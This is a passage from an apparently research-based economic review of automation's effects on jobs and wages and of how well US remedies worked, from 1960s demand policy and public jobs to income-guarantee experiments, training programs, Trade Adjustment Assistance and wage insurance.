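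Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that new tasks have not kept up with automation since the late 1980s. The table shows average yearly changes for the United States. The first three rows give the effect on labor demand, measured by total private-sector wages per person in the population.

| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement by automation | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
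| Net effect of the two | −0.01% | −0.35% |
| Growth in output per person | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth in total wages per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the shortfall in new tasks reduced labor demand by about 10% over the later period. Slower growth in output per person held down wages even more. Total wages still grew, which helps explain why the shortfall did not lead to mass unemployment.

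### Slow adoption, except where the machines arrived

New technologies took decades to spread because firms had to make many other changes to use them well. Vickers and Ziebarth note that steam added little to British growth before 1830, and that factories had to rearrange their shop floors before electricity made them much more productive. When change is slow, employers can shrink their workforce by not replacing people who retire or quit, and young people have time to choose other occupations.

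Telephone automation hurt existing operators more than young women entering the workforce. AT&T took decades to automate its whole network, but each city changed over suddenly. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who reached working age after the change found other jobs, many as secretaries or in restaurants. Ten years after the change, people who had been operators when it happened were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had not yet changed over, and those who did work tended to have lower-paid occupations.

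The automation commission had some evidence that adoption was speeding up. One of its studies of 20 major innovations found that the average time from discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years before 1920 to 14 after World War II. The sample was small and included only successful inventions, but the result suggests that governments cannot count on long delays before a new technology reaches the market.

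### Lasting losses of earnings

The commission wrote that a displaced worker would probably take a pay cut even in the best circumstances, but it could not say how large the cut would be or how long it would last. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to study workers who lost their jobs in a large layoff after at least six years with the same employer. They compared these workers with similar ones who kept their jobs to estimate what the displaced workers would otherwise have earned.

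The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left, as their employers got into difficulty. Several years after leaving, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found jobs at similar firms, perhaps because they had lost seniority or skills that only their old employer valued. The estimate leaves out people who stopped working altogether, so the true average loss was probably larger.

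Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an especially bad place to lose a job, with a deep recession and a collapsing steel industry. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek found smaller earnings losses in Connecticut in the 1990s and early 2000s, about 12% to 15% after six years. Using national Social Security records, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 how much men with at least three years in their jobs lost over their lifetimes after being let go in a large layoff. They lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. A strong economy therefore roughly halves the damage but does not prevent it. Sullivan and von Wachter also found that men displaced in Pennsylvania had death rates 10% to 15% higher than expected 20 years later.

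These studies measure the cost of losing a job for any reason, and most of the workers probably did not lose theirs to automation. Bessen and three colleagues studied automation directly, using Dutch records of firms that had spent heavily on it. Over five years, the workers at those firms lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay on average, mainly because more of them left and spent time out of work. That is much less than workers lose after mass layoffs, partly because the average includes everyone who kept their job. Automation at these firms was also gradual, and other employers were still hiring.

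### Places that did not recover

National employment can look healthy while a town that depends on one industry collapses. American coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and the automation commission's chairman called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it." Forecasters often assumed that people would move to where the jobs were, but many stayed because of their homes and families.

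More recent studies have tried to separate the effects of technology from those of trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared about 700 US local labor markets from 1980 to 2007. Places whose industries competed with Chinese imports lost employment, especially among people without a college education. Places with many routine jobs that computers could do lost middle-paid jobs, but total employment there did not fall. In a later study, the same researchers found that the places hit by Chinese imports still had lower employment in 2019, about a decade after the surge in imports leveled off.

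Industrial robots had effects more like those of imports. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and lowered wages by about 0.4%. They put the total loss by 2007 at roughly 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues had estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Both totals depend on assumptions about how losses in one place affect others, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that trade eliminated more jobs than robots did in those years. Trade can also weaken one of the main offsets to automation, the creation of new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese competition.

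### Less educated men and unequal wages

A forecast of low unemployment can be right while fewer men have jobs, because many have stopped looking for work. In 1964, 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 with a high school education or less were working or looking for work, according to a 2016 report by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. By 2015 that share had fallen to 83%. Among college graduates it fell only from 98% to 94%. Some of the men who left the labor force went onto disability benefits. Vickers and Ziebarth describe the growth of that program as one of the government's most important responses to the decline of manufacturing, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

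Technology explains only part of the fall. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed why American employment declined between 1999 and 2018 and found that Chinese imports mattered most, followed by robots. More generous disability benefits and the rising number of men with prison records also seem to have contributed. The fall began decades before Chinese imports or robots could have had much effect.

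Wages also grew further apart. Around 1980, an American college graduate earned about one and a half times as much as a high school graduate, and by the early 2010s nearly twice as much. The kinds of new work available help explain this. Between 1940 and 1980, many new job titles were in middle-paid factory and office work. Autor and colleagues found that since then, new work for people without a college education has mostly been in low-paid personal and health services. Acemoglu, quoted in Robohub's *Study Finds Stronger Links Between Automation and Inequality*, has called this a "double whammy" for low-skill workers, because automation takes their old jobs while the new tasks mostly go to people with more skills.

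Technology's share of the blame for rising wage inequality is hard to measure. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that wage inequality had risen mostly in the early 1980s and then leveled off, while computers kept improving and spreading. In the early 1980s, inflation also cut the real value of the minimum wage, and unions lost many members. But since 1980, groups of workers whose tasks were easiest to automate have done worse than others, which is hard to explain by the decline of unions and the minimum wage alone.

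### A general law, or conditions that happened to hold?

Demand for labor keeps up with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. That share was roughly constant for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. Some economists have treated the recovery of employment as close to a law, arguing that people always want more and will spend whatever machines save on something that creates work. Autor and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this argument overlooks the condition about workers' share. Even if people always want more, workers may not be the cheapest way to provide it.

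Mass unemployment seems not to have followed because machines could do only some tasks, customers still wanted more of many products, new tasks needed people, and firms took a long time to change. These conditions usually held, but each has failed somewhere. Mechanical switching did nearly all of a telephone operator's job, Americans had as much cloth as they wanted, and new tasks have offset only half of displacement since 1987. These failures did not cause mass unemployment because they did not all happen across the economy at once.

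That is still useful evidence, because employment recovered after technologies as different as steam, electricity and computers. Anyone who predicts permanent mass unemployment should therefore explain which conditions for recovery will fail and why. But in every case machines could do only a limited range of work, so these were not independent tests. Two centuries of recovery provide little evidence about what would happen without that limit, and whether it still holds for AI is a separate question.

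Public policy and the state of the labor market also affected the outcome. Vickers and Ziebarth write that none of the past successes was "foreordained", and that Britain's Industrial Revolution could easily have failed if Parliament had been less able to reorganize property rights. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation does more for labor demand when workers are scarce and well paid, because replacing them saves more money. They suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States.

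## Did demand policy, public jobs and income guarantees work?

The commission's three broadest remedies each did part of what its members hoped. Tax cuts and military spending pushed American unemployment below 4% in the late 1960s, but inflation rose too, and by the 1980s governments had stopped trying to hold unemployment that low. Public service employment peaked at 755,000 people in 1978, though economists disagreed about how many of the jobs were new. Congress considered and rejected a general income floor. Experiments suggest that people with such a floor would have worked somewhat less but most would have kept working.

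### Demand policy: a tax cut, then a war

The commission's target was unemployment of 3.5% or less by the start of 1967. The main measure for reaching it, a tax cut Congress made in early 1964, was already in force. The cut was worth $11.6 billion, according to EBSCO's *Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cuts Stimulate the U.S. Economy*, or a little under 2% of national output.

*The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut* (Prachowny, 2000) reconstructs the reasoning behind the tax cut. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers defined potential output as what the country could produce at 4% unemployment, and estimated that actual output was about $30 billion a year short of that. The council thought a tax cut of about $10 billion would close the gap because people would spend most of the money, businesses would then pay out more in wages and profits, and the recipients would spend more in turn.

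Prachowny accuses the council of "egregious mistakes" and argues that its numerical predictions are virtually impossible to match with the results. But when he ran his own small model of the economy, he found that the tax cut did eliminate the gap, a finding that is more persuasive because he is such a severe critic.

The timing helps separate the effects of the tax cut from those of the war. Unemployment fell from 5.4% in February 1964 to 4.4% in July 1965, when President Johnson announced a large increase in troops for Vietnam. Military spending had been falling slightly until then, so the war cannot explain much of that drop. It probably explains most of the next percentage-point drop. Yearly military spending rose from about $51 billion in fiscal 1965 to $82 billion in fiscal 1968, an increase more than two and a half times the size of the tax cut. The armed forces also grew by nearly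 900,000 people, about 1% of the labor force, many of whom would otherwise have wanted civilian jobs. Unemployment was still 3.9% in January 1967, so the country missed the commission's deadline, but the rate averaged 3.5% in 1969.

By then consumer prices were rising by more than 5% a year, compared with a little over 1% in 1964. The council's own method called for higher taxes once output passed its potential, but Congress did not raise them until June 1968, when it passed a temporary surcharge. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had warned Kennedy in 1962 that "tax reduction is highly irreversible". Prachowny blames the fact that taxes were easier to cut than to raise, more than any flaw in the theory, for discrediting demand policy. The commission's target of 3.5% unemployment would have made the problem harder, since it was half a point below the rate the council had assumed in its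 estimate of full capacity.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps raised a deeper objection in the late 1960s. They argued that if a government holds unemployment too low, workers and firms come to expect inflation and build it into wages and prices, so inflation keeps rising. The 1970s persuaded many economists that they were right. In late 1970 unemployment was about 6% and inflation was still above 5%, and the decade's oil shocks made both worse. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 set an interim target of 4% adult unemployment, but the law had no force, according to *Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA)*, an article from NJFAC, a group that campaigns for full employment. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates to bring down inflation, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982.

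The 1960s still show that demand can offset much displacement. Civilian employment rose by about 8.6 million between 1964 and 1969 while output per hour kept growing, so employers created jobs much faster than machines eliminated them. Inflation limited how far demand could reduce unemployment, and a wave of displacement could make inflation rise at a higher unemployment rate if the unemployed could not do the available jobs. But nobody knows in advance how low unemployment can go before inflation rises. In 2019 American unemployment averaged 3.7% with inflation of about 2%, a combination that many economists of the late 1970s would have thought impossible.

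### Public jobs, 1971–81

The commission argued that filling its proposed 500,000 public jobs would be "almost costless", because the unemployed already consumed without producing. It also foresaw the main objection, that the new jobs would replace existing ones, so local governments would have to show that they could use the new workers without cutting jobs they already paid for.

Congress passed a public jobs bill only after unemployment rose again. President Nixon vetoed the first one in 1970 but signed the Emergency Employment Act in 1971, which provided $2.25 billion over two years. Cook, Adams and Rawlins (1985), in *Public Service Employment*, put the program's peak at about 185,000 jobs in July 1972. The commission had wanted public jobs to go first to the people employers were least likely to hire, but local governments could hire almost anyone who had been out of work for a week,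 and they picked people much like their existing staff. Of those hired, 72% were men and about three-quarters had at least finished high school.

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 replaced it with a small jobs program for areas of high unemployment, alongside training. A year later, in a much worse recession, Congress added a larger program for the whole country. Enrollment rose from about 300,000 in May 1977, when President Carter's stimulus money arrived, to a peak of 755,000 in April 1978. That was about 50% more than the commission had first asked for, but only about one job for every eight unemployed people. The Works Progress Administration, the main jobs program of the 1930s, had employed more than 3 million people when about 9 million others were out of work. Enrollment also peaked three years after unemployment did, very late for a program meant to fight a recession.

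The jobs seem to have raised people's later earnings a little. Cook and colleagues cite a study which found that people who entered in fiscal 1976 earned about $300 (about 6%) more a year over the next two years than they otherwise would have. These estimates are shaky because researchers had to choose a comparison group from survey data. In a 1987 review of the evaluations, Burt Barnow found that results varied widely with that choice and that women generally gained more than men.

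### How many of the jobs were new?

A city that gets federal money for ten park workers may hire ten more people, or it may use the money to pay ten it would have employed anyway. Economists call the second outcome fiscal substitution. George Johnson and James Tomola made the most damaging estimates of it. They used statistics to estimate how many people state and local governments would have employed without the programs, then compared this with actual employment.

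The table lists their results alongside later ones from Cook and colleagues; McLaughlin's *Effects of Eliminating Public Service Employment* (1981), a Congressional Budget Office paper; and Ellwood and Welty's *Public Service Employment and Mandatory Work*, a review of many programs.

| Estimate | Programs covered | Share that merely replaced local spending |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Tomola, 1975 | 1971 act | 39% in the first quarter, 67% after two years |
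| Johnson and Tomola, 1977 | Both acts, through 1975 | None after one quarter, 58% after a year, 100% after 18 months |
| Cook and colleagues, field study | 1973 act, 1977–80 | 18% in July 1977, falling to 11% in December 1980 |
| Cook and colleagues, 30 large cities | 1973 act, 1977–79 | 70% in 1977, 23% in 1978, 29% in 1979 |
| McLaughlin | Earlier programs | 50% to 60% on the weight of the evidence |
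| Ellwood and Welty | Carefully run programs | Near 25% |

Critics found Johnson and Tomola's results fragile. One economist who reworked the data got estimates from 0% to 80% after a year, depending on his assumptions. The method also missed jobs that local governments passed on to charities and other nonprofits, because counts of government employees don't include those jobs. And it relied on past trends when some cities were shrinking. In eight financially distressed cities that Cook and colleagues studied, city employment fell by 9% between 1970 and 1976, so a trend line would exaggerate how many people those cities would have employed on their own.

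The field study avoided these problems but depended on judgment. Local economists and political scientists in about 40 places read budgets, interviewed officials and classified each use of a federally paid worker. In December 1979 they counted 35% of the jobs as new on the grounds that the employer would otherwise have cut the service. Officials had an incentive to claim this, since federal rules banned substitution. If the researchers were wrong about half of these cases, the substitution rate for that round would rise from 14% to nearly a third.

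Both sides may be roughly right about different programs. Johnson and Tomola studied the early years, when local governments could hire almost anyone for almost any work. From late 1976, Congress required local governments to put many new workers on special projects lasting no more than a year and to give more of the places to people who had been unemployed for months. The big-city estimates show substitution falling sharply after this, though the 1977 figure is too imprecise to rely on much. A quarter seems a fair guess for substitution in a tightly run program, and half or more in a loosely run one that lasts long enough for local budgets to adjust.

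### A guaranteed job in an Austrian town

Much better evidence comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, where sociologists in the 1930s documented what happened to people after the only factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the program so that they could evaluate it, which they did in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

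Participants had about eight weeks of preparation. Some then took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a social enterprise on projects for the town, for at least the collectively agreed minimum wage. They could refuse a job without losing benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

Kasy and Lehner randomly assigned the first 62 participants to start at one of two dates four months apart, and compared those already working with those still waiting. They also compared the town with a weighted mix of similar towns, using weights fixed before the program began. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared. If each guaranteed job had eliminated an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5% of the labor force, but they found no such rise. Participants were better off financially and reported more structure to their days, more social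 contact and more recognition from others. Their physical health changed little, if at all.

In a briefing on the program, INET Oxford forecast a cost of €29,841 per person per year, close to the roughly €30,000 that a year of unemployment benefits costs in Austria. The final evaluation found that the employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28%, but the extra cost shrank after 18 months as more people moved into unsubsidized work. A similar program would save less in the United States, because unemployment benefits there are lower and run out much sooner.

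This is strong evidence that a well-run program can employ nearly all the long-term unemployed in one town. But the town's labor force was only about 4,000. Nobody yet knows whether a government could find useful work and competent supervisors for a million people at once, or whether employers would have to raise wages to compete.

### The negative income tax experiments

The commission only asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which The New York Review of Books still called its most radical suggestion. Under such a tax, the payment to a family is:

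Payment = guarantee − (reduction rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $3,000 and a reduction rate of 50%, a family earning $2,000 receives $2,000 in payments, for a total income of $4,000. Payments stop when earnings reach $6,000. A 30% rate would give people more reason to work, but payments would continue until earnings reached $10,000. Many more families would qualify, and the program would cost far more. Every version involves a trade-off between the size of the guarantee, the reward for working and the cost.

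Between 1968 and 1982, the federal government paid for four experiments that randomly assigned low-income families either to a comparison group or to plans with different income guarantees and different rates at which benefits fell as earnings rose.

| Place | Began | Families | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968 | About 1,350 | Mostly working couples in cities |
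| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970 | About 800 | Rural families |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970 | About 4,800 | Couples and single parents |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971 | About 1,800 | Black families, mostly single mothers |

Philip Robins combined the results in 1985. Husbands worked about 5% fewer hours, single mothers about 13% fewer and wives about 21% fewer. The wives' percentage was large because they had worked few hours to begin with. The reductions came to about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands and three for single mothers and wives. Few men quit work altogether, but people who lost a job tended to take longer to find another. Some of the reduction was not real, because researchers who checked official wage records found that some families had hidden earnings from the people who set their payments.

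These reductions were smaller than opponents had feared, but they were expensive. When a family earns less, part of each payment only replaces lost wages, so the government must spend well over a dollar to raise its income by a dollar.

The most damaging result concerned marriage rather than work. Researchers in Seattle and Denver reported in the 1970s that the payments had caused many more couples to separate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who had helped design Nixon's income plan, said in 1978 that he had been wrong about a guaranteed income. In 1990, a decade after Congress had given up on the idea, Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data and concluded that the payments had not broken up marriages.

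### Nixon's plan and its partial successors

In August 1969, without waiting for the experiments' results, Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with children, less than half the poverty line. The payment would have fallen by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned above $720, reaching zero at earnings of $3,920. Adults able to work would have had to register for work or training.

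The House passed the plan in 1970 and a revised version in 1971, but it failed in the Senate both times. Conservatives objected that it would add millions of working families to the welfare rolls. Welfare activists thought the guarantee was insultingly low and asked for $5,500. Senators also showed that some families could lose more in food stamps, housing and medical benefits than they gained by earning more, which defeated the plan's main purpose.

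Congress salvaged two pieces. One was Supplemental Security Income, enacted in 1972, which provides a national income floor for people who are elderly, blind or disabled. It now supports more than 7 million people. Nobody expected most recipients to work, so there was little argument about work incentives.

Unlike an income guarantee, the Earned Income Tax Credit, which began in 1975, pays nothing to people without earnings and at first rises with each dollar earned. Russell Long, who chaired the Senate committee that had blocked Nixon's plan, championed it. The credit originally paid at most $400 a year. After several expansions, a parent with three children can receive more than $8,000, and the total cost exceeds $60 billion a year. Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman found that single mothers became more likely to work after the 1986 expansion. Henrik Kleven has since argued that welfare reform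 and a strong economy explain most of the larger increase in their employment in the 1990s. The credit pays nothing to a displaced worker who is out of work for a whole year, and very little to one without children.

### Recent cash trials

The largest recent American trial gave more money, with fewer conditions, than most of the earlier experiments. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that people with the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week and earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 less a year, not counting the payments. They did not find better jobs. They spent more on food, rent and helping relatives. Their stress and mental health improved early on, but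 those gains faded by the second year.

Finland's 2017–18 trial was more relevant to displacement because all 2,000 recipients had been unemployed. They received €560 a month and kept it if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, though a change in benefit rules that year makes the result hard to interpret. In Germany, just over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, and they did not work noticeably less.

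All these payments had an end date, and people may be reluctant to leave a job for money that will stop in three years. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce total employment, although more people worked part-time. This is some evidence that permanent payments don't lead people to stop working, but the dividend is far too small to live on.

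A larger gap in the evidence is that every trial measured whether people with extra money chose to work less when jobs were available. If machines had made many people unemployable, the work incentive would matter much less, and the important questions would be whether the payment was enough to live on and who would pay for it.

### A verdict on each

Demand policy achieved the most. It helped people across the labor market, especially those whom employers usually hired last. Unemployment among nonwhite workers fell from 9.6% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, though it was still about twice the white rate. The policy also caused inflation and was partly responsible for the long, painful effort to end it. Politicians gave up on the policy because they had found it easy to cut taxes but very hard to raise them.

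Public jobs reached fewer people and cost more per person. McLaughlin's figures imply that a job cost about $10,300 a year in 1981. Each additional job cost nearly $14,000 if a quarter of the jobs would have existed anyway, and about $23,000 if 55% would have. She estimated that if the program ended, participants would lose only 35 to 50 cents for every dollar of federal spending cut, because 30% of the money went to fringe benefits, administration and training, and many participants would find other work or receive benefits. Her estimate leaves out the value of what they produced.

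The program lost its political support when Congress tried to fix it. In 1978 lawmakers lowered the pay and reserved the jobs for poorer people who had been out of work longer. The share of new participants from families on public assistance rose from 22% to 30%, but mayors found the workers less useful for running city services. *Shattering the Myth of Failure* (Johnson and Lopez, 1997), a sympathetic review of public jobs programs, acknowledges that press reports of fraud had also given the program a bad name. When President Reagan proposed ending it in 1981, nonprofit groups protested and most local officials kept quiet. Enrollment fell from 307,000 to about 131,000 by the end of May, and a severe recession began in July.

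The income floor is the hardest to judge because the United States built only parts of it. Those parts have helped elderly and disabled people and low-paid parents a good deal. An able-bodied adult without children who has used up unemployment benefits still gets almost no federal cash support, and a permanently displaced worker could easily end up in that position. Congress rejected a floor for such people because too many members disliked paying people who could work, while others would not vote for the proposed guarantee because it was too small. The experiments did not show that such a floor would fail.

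## Did training, job matching, relocation and wage insurance work?

Personal help with finding a job has the best-tested record of the commission's smaller remedies and related programs. Wage insurance, which covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, looks promising for older workers. Training has helped some people a lot and others hardly at all, and economists still disagree about whether it helped workers displaced by imports. Congress spent very little on relocation and never created the federal employment service the commission wanted.

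### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People usually sign up for training after a setback, so comparing their earnings before and after can overstate its effect. Suppose a machinist earning $40,000 a year loses her job, earns $20,000 in the year she enrolls in a course, and earns $32,000 two years later. In a before-and-after comparison, the course appears to have raised her earnings by $12,000. But if similar machinists who took no course recovered to $31,000, it raised them by only $1,000. Economists call the drop in earnings before enrollment "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, who documented it in 1978.

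A comparison group solves the problem only if its members fared as well as the trainees would have without training. That is hard to guarantee, because people who choose training may be more determined than others, or may have had fewer job offers. Ashenfelter and David Card showed in 1985 that results changed with the choice of comparison group, and Robert LaLonde found in 1986 that statistical methods did not reproduce the results of a randomized trial (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). In such a trial, chance decides who is offered training, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. According to *What's Known About the Effects of Publicly Funded Employment and Training*, a review for the Labor Department, estimates from studies without random assignment may vary more but still support the same general conclusions.

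### Training for displaced workers became training for the poor

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962 to retrain people who lost their jobs to automation. The expected job losses did not materialize, according to *Employment and Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith 2016), and the program soon served mainly poor people with little education or work experience. About 1.9 million people enrolled between 1963 and 1972. Two-thirds trained in classrooms, and the rest trained on the job, with the government paying up to half their wages for up to six months. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress called the program "experimental in scale" and wanted it expanded.

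Ashenfelter used Social Security records to compare people who trained under the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1964 with other workers. He estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by about half that five years later. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no clear decline. These were useful gains when many trainees earned less than $3,000 a year, but the estimates depend on how he allowed for the drop in trainees' earnings just before training.

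Better evidence came from a randomized study of programs under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, reported in *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997). The study covered 21,000 disadvantaged adults and out-of-school youths in 16 local areas. Over 30 months, the offer of a place raised women's earnings by about 10% and men's by about 5%. The effect of taking part was larger, because these averages include many people who were offered a place but never enrolled. Young people gained nothing, and Congress sharply cut their part of the program.

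The next big trial tested programs under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which served disadvantaged adults and displaced workers at local job centers. As Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* explains, researchers randomly divided job seekers in 28 local areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get personal help from staff, including skills assessments and career counseling. The third could get that help and apply for training money. More than 34,000 people took part between November 2011 and April 2013, when unemployment was around 8%.

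Mathematica found that personal help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 (7% to 20%) over 30 months, depending on whether researchers used surveys or government records. The 15-month edition of *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) had already reported a gain of about $600 a quarter.

Access to training money added no clear gain. But only a minority of the people who could apply for it received any, and many people in the other groups paid for courses in other ways. By the start of the second year, all three groups were enrolling in training at about the same rate. The trial is therefore better evidence about this source of money than about training itself.

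Displaced workers seem to have gained less from these programs than disadvantaged adults. Carolyn Heinrich, Peter Mueser and colleagues compared participants in 12 states with similar job seekers. Disadvantaged adults soon earned several hundred dollars more a quarter than their comparison group, while displaced workers at first earned less than theirs and later gained less than disadvantaged adults did. Displaced workers usually give up more pay while training, and a short course may not make up for experience that only their old employer valued.

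### Training built around particular employers

Some newer programs start with an industry that is hiring, such as health care or information technology, and design courses with its employers. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four such programs and found that the programs raised earnings by about 12% to 34% after training. Participants gained mainly by getting into better-paid occupations rather than by working more.

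One of the four, Project QUEST in San Antonio, began after Levi Strauss closed a factory there in 1990. Its trial, however, enrolled low-income adults, many of whom trained as nurses or other health workers. Participants earned no more than the comparison group at first, but by the sixth year they earned about $5,000 a year more.

These are the best results for any kind of training in the United States, but the programs test applicants' basic skills and motivation and turn many away. They also help participants with problems such as child care, and their staff know the employers. A government that opened the same courses to everyone would probably get smaller gains. The trials enrolled mostly low-paid or young people, so they provide little evidence about a 50-year-old who has lost a well-paid job.

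In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly by moving into less exposed work. Many had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The gains are surprisingly large given that the randomized trial found no clear benefit from training money. Training may have improved since then, and the people who chose it may also have had better prospects than those who did not.

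### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American program for experienced workers who had lost their jobs. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for people displaced by imports or by their employer's move abroad. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022.

For much of its history, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program reached few of the people it was meant for, and union leaders called it "burial insurance". For more than six years after it began, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, according to Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% in 1980 to less than 15%. From 2004 to 2006, the program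 covered about 130,000 workers a year, too few to match the job losses from Chinese imports, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

#### The 2012 evaluation

Studies of the workers who did get help have conflicting results. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes the official evaluation, which followed people who had mostly lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. Researchers matched participants in 25 states with unemployed people who were not eligible but had similar ages, schooling, past pay and local job markets. Participants spent about eight times as many weeks in training and education, so they earned less in the first two years.

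By the fourth year, participants had almost caught up. They earned about $3,300 a year less than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and about the same as similar people who had used up their benefits. The first comparison probably understates the program's effect and the second overstates it, so the truth probably lies between the two. Claimants include people who found work within a few weeks and never needed the program, while people who use up their benefits have had unusual trouble finding work.

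Younger participants caught up by the middle of the third year, but older ones never did. Of the trainees who had learned an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% were working in that occupation. The evaluators estimated that the program cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned, not counting any support it helped win for freer trade.

#### Hyman's study

Hyman used differences among the investigators who decided applications to the program. When workers from a plant applied, the Labor Department gave the case to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved many more cases from the same industry than others did, so similar groups of workers could get different answers depending on who handled their case, which is close to random assignment.

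The study followed about 300,000 workers for up to ten years. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in pay while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more than those not approved. About a third of the gain came from higher pay, and the rest from spending more time in work. Where unemployment was high, approval also made workers more likely to move to another area or change industry. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, which suggests that workers had learned skills that soon went out of date.

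#### Can both be right?

The choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement. When Hyman compared approved workers directly with rejected ones, the approved workers earned $964 a year less after training, but when he used differences between investigators, they earned about $10,300 a year more. Approved workers must have had worse prospects to begin with, perhaps because their industries were losing more business to imports. The 2012 evaluators matched people on many characteristics but acknowledged that they could have missed others. If they missed a similar difference in prospects, the program would have looked worse than it was.

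Bad timing probably also made the program look worse in the 2012 evaluation. About half the trainees finished their courses after the recession began in December 2007, whereas many people in the comparison group had already gone back to work. The workers Hyman studied lost their jobs in both good and bad years. The evaluation's shorter follow-up matters less than it might seem, because the gains Hyman found were largest soon after training.

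The studies also covered different people. Hyman's results apply best to stand-alone rural factories and to workers who earned less than $50,000 a year, and his data left out Michigan and Ohio. His method measures the effect on borderline cases, where approval depended on the investigator. Almost any investigator would have approved workers whose jobs had obviously gone abroad, and those workers may have gained more or less than the borderline cases did.

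Hyman may also have overestimated the gains. He measured the effect of approval, but the 2012 evaluators found that only about half of eligible workers received any substantial help. If the same was true of his sample, each participant gained about $100,000 over ten years, which is a lot for people who had earned about $27,000 a year and mostly took short vocational courses. He tried to select workers likely to take part, so the gain per participant may be lower. Even with the gains he estimated, he put the program's annual rate of return at between zero and 9.1%, so it may only have broken even. Training probably helped many displaced workers who finished it when employers were hiring, but how much is unclear.

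The program may also have served its political purpose. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses from foreign competition reduced President Bush's vote more in places where officials had rejected more applications for help.

### Wage insurance

In 2002 Congress gave some workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of trade an alternative to training. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government would pay up to half the difference for two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $44,000 a year to $34,000 could get $5,000 a year.

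*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied a later version of the program using records of 76,500 workers. It compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, it subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed.

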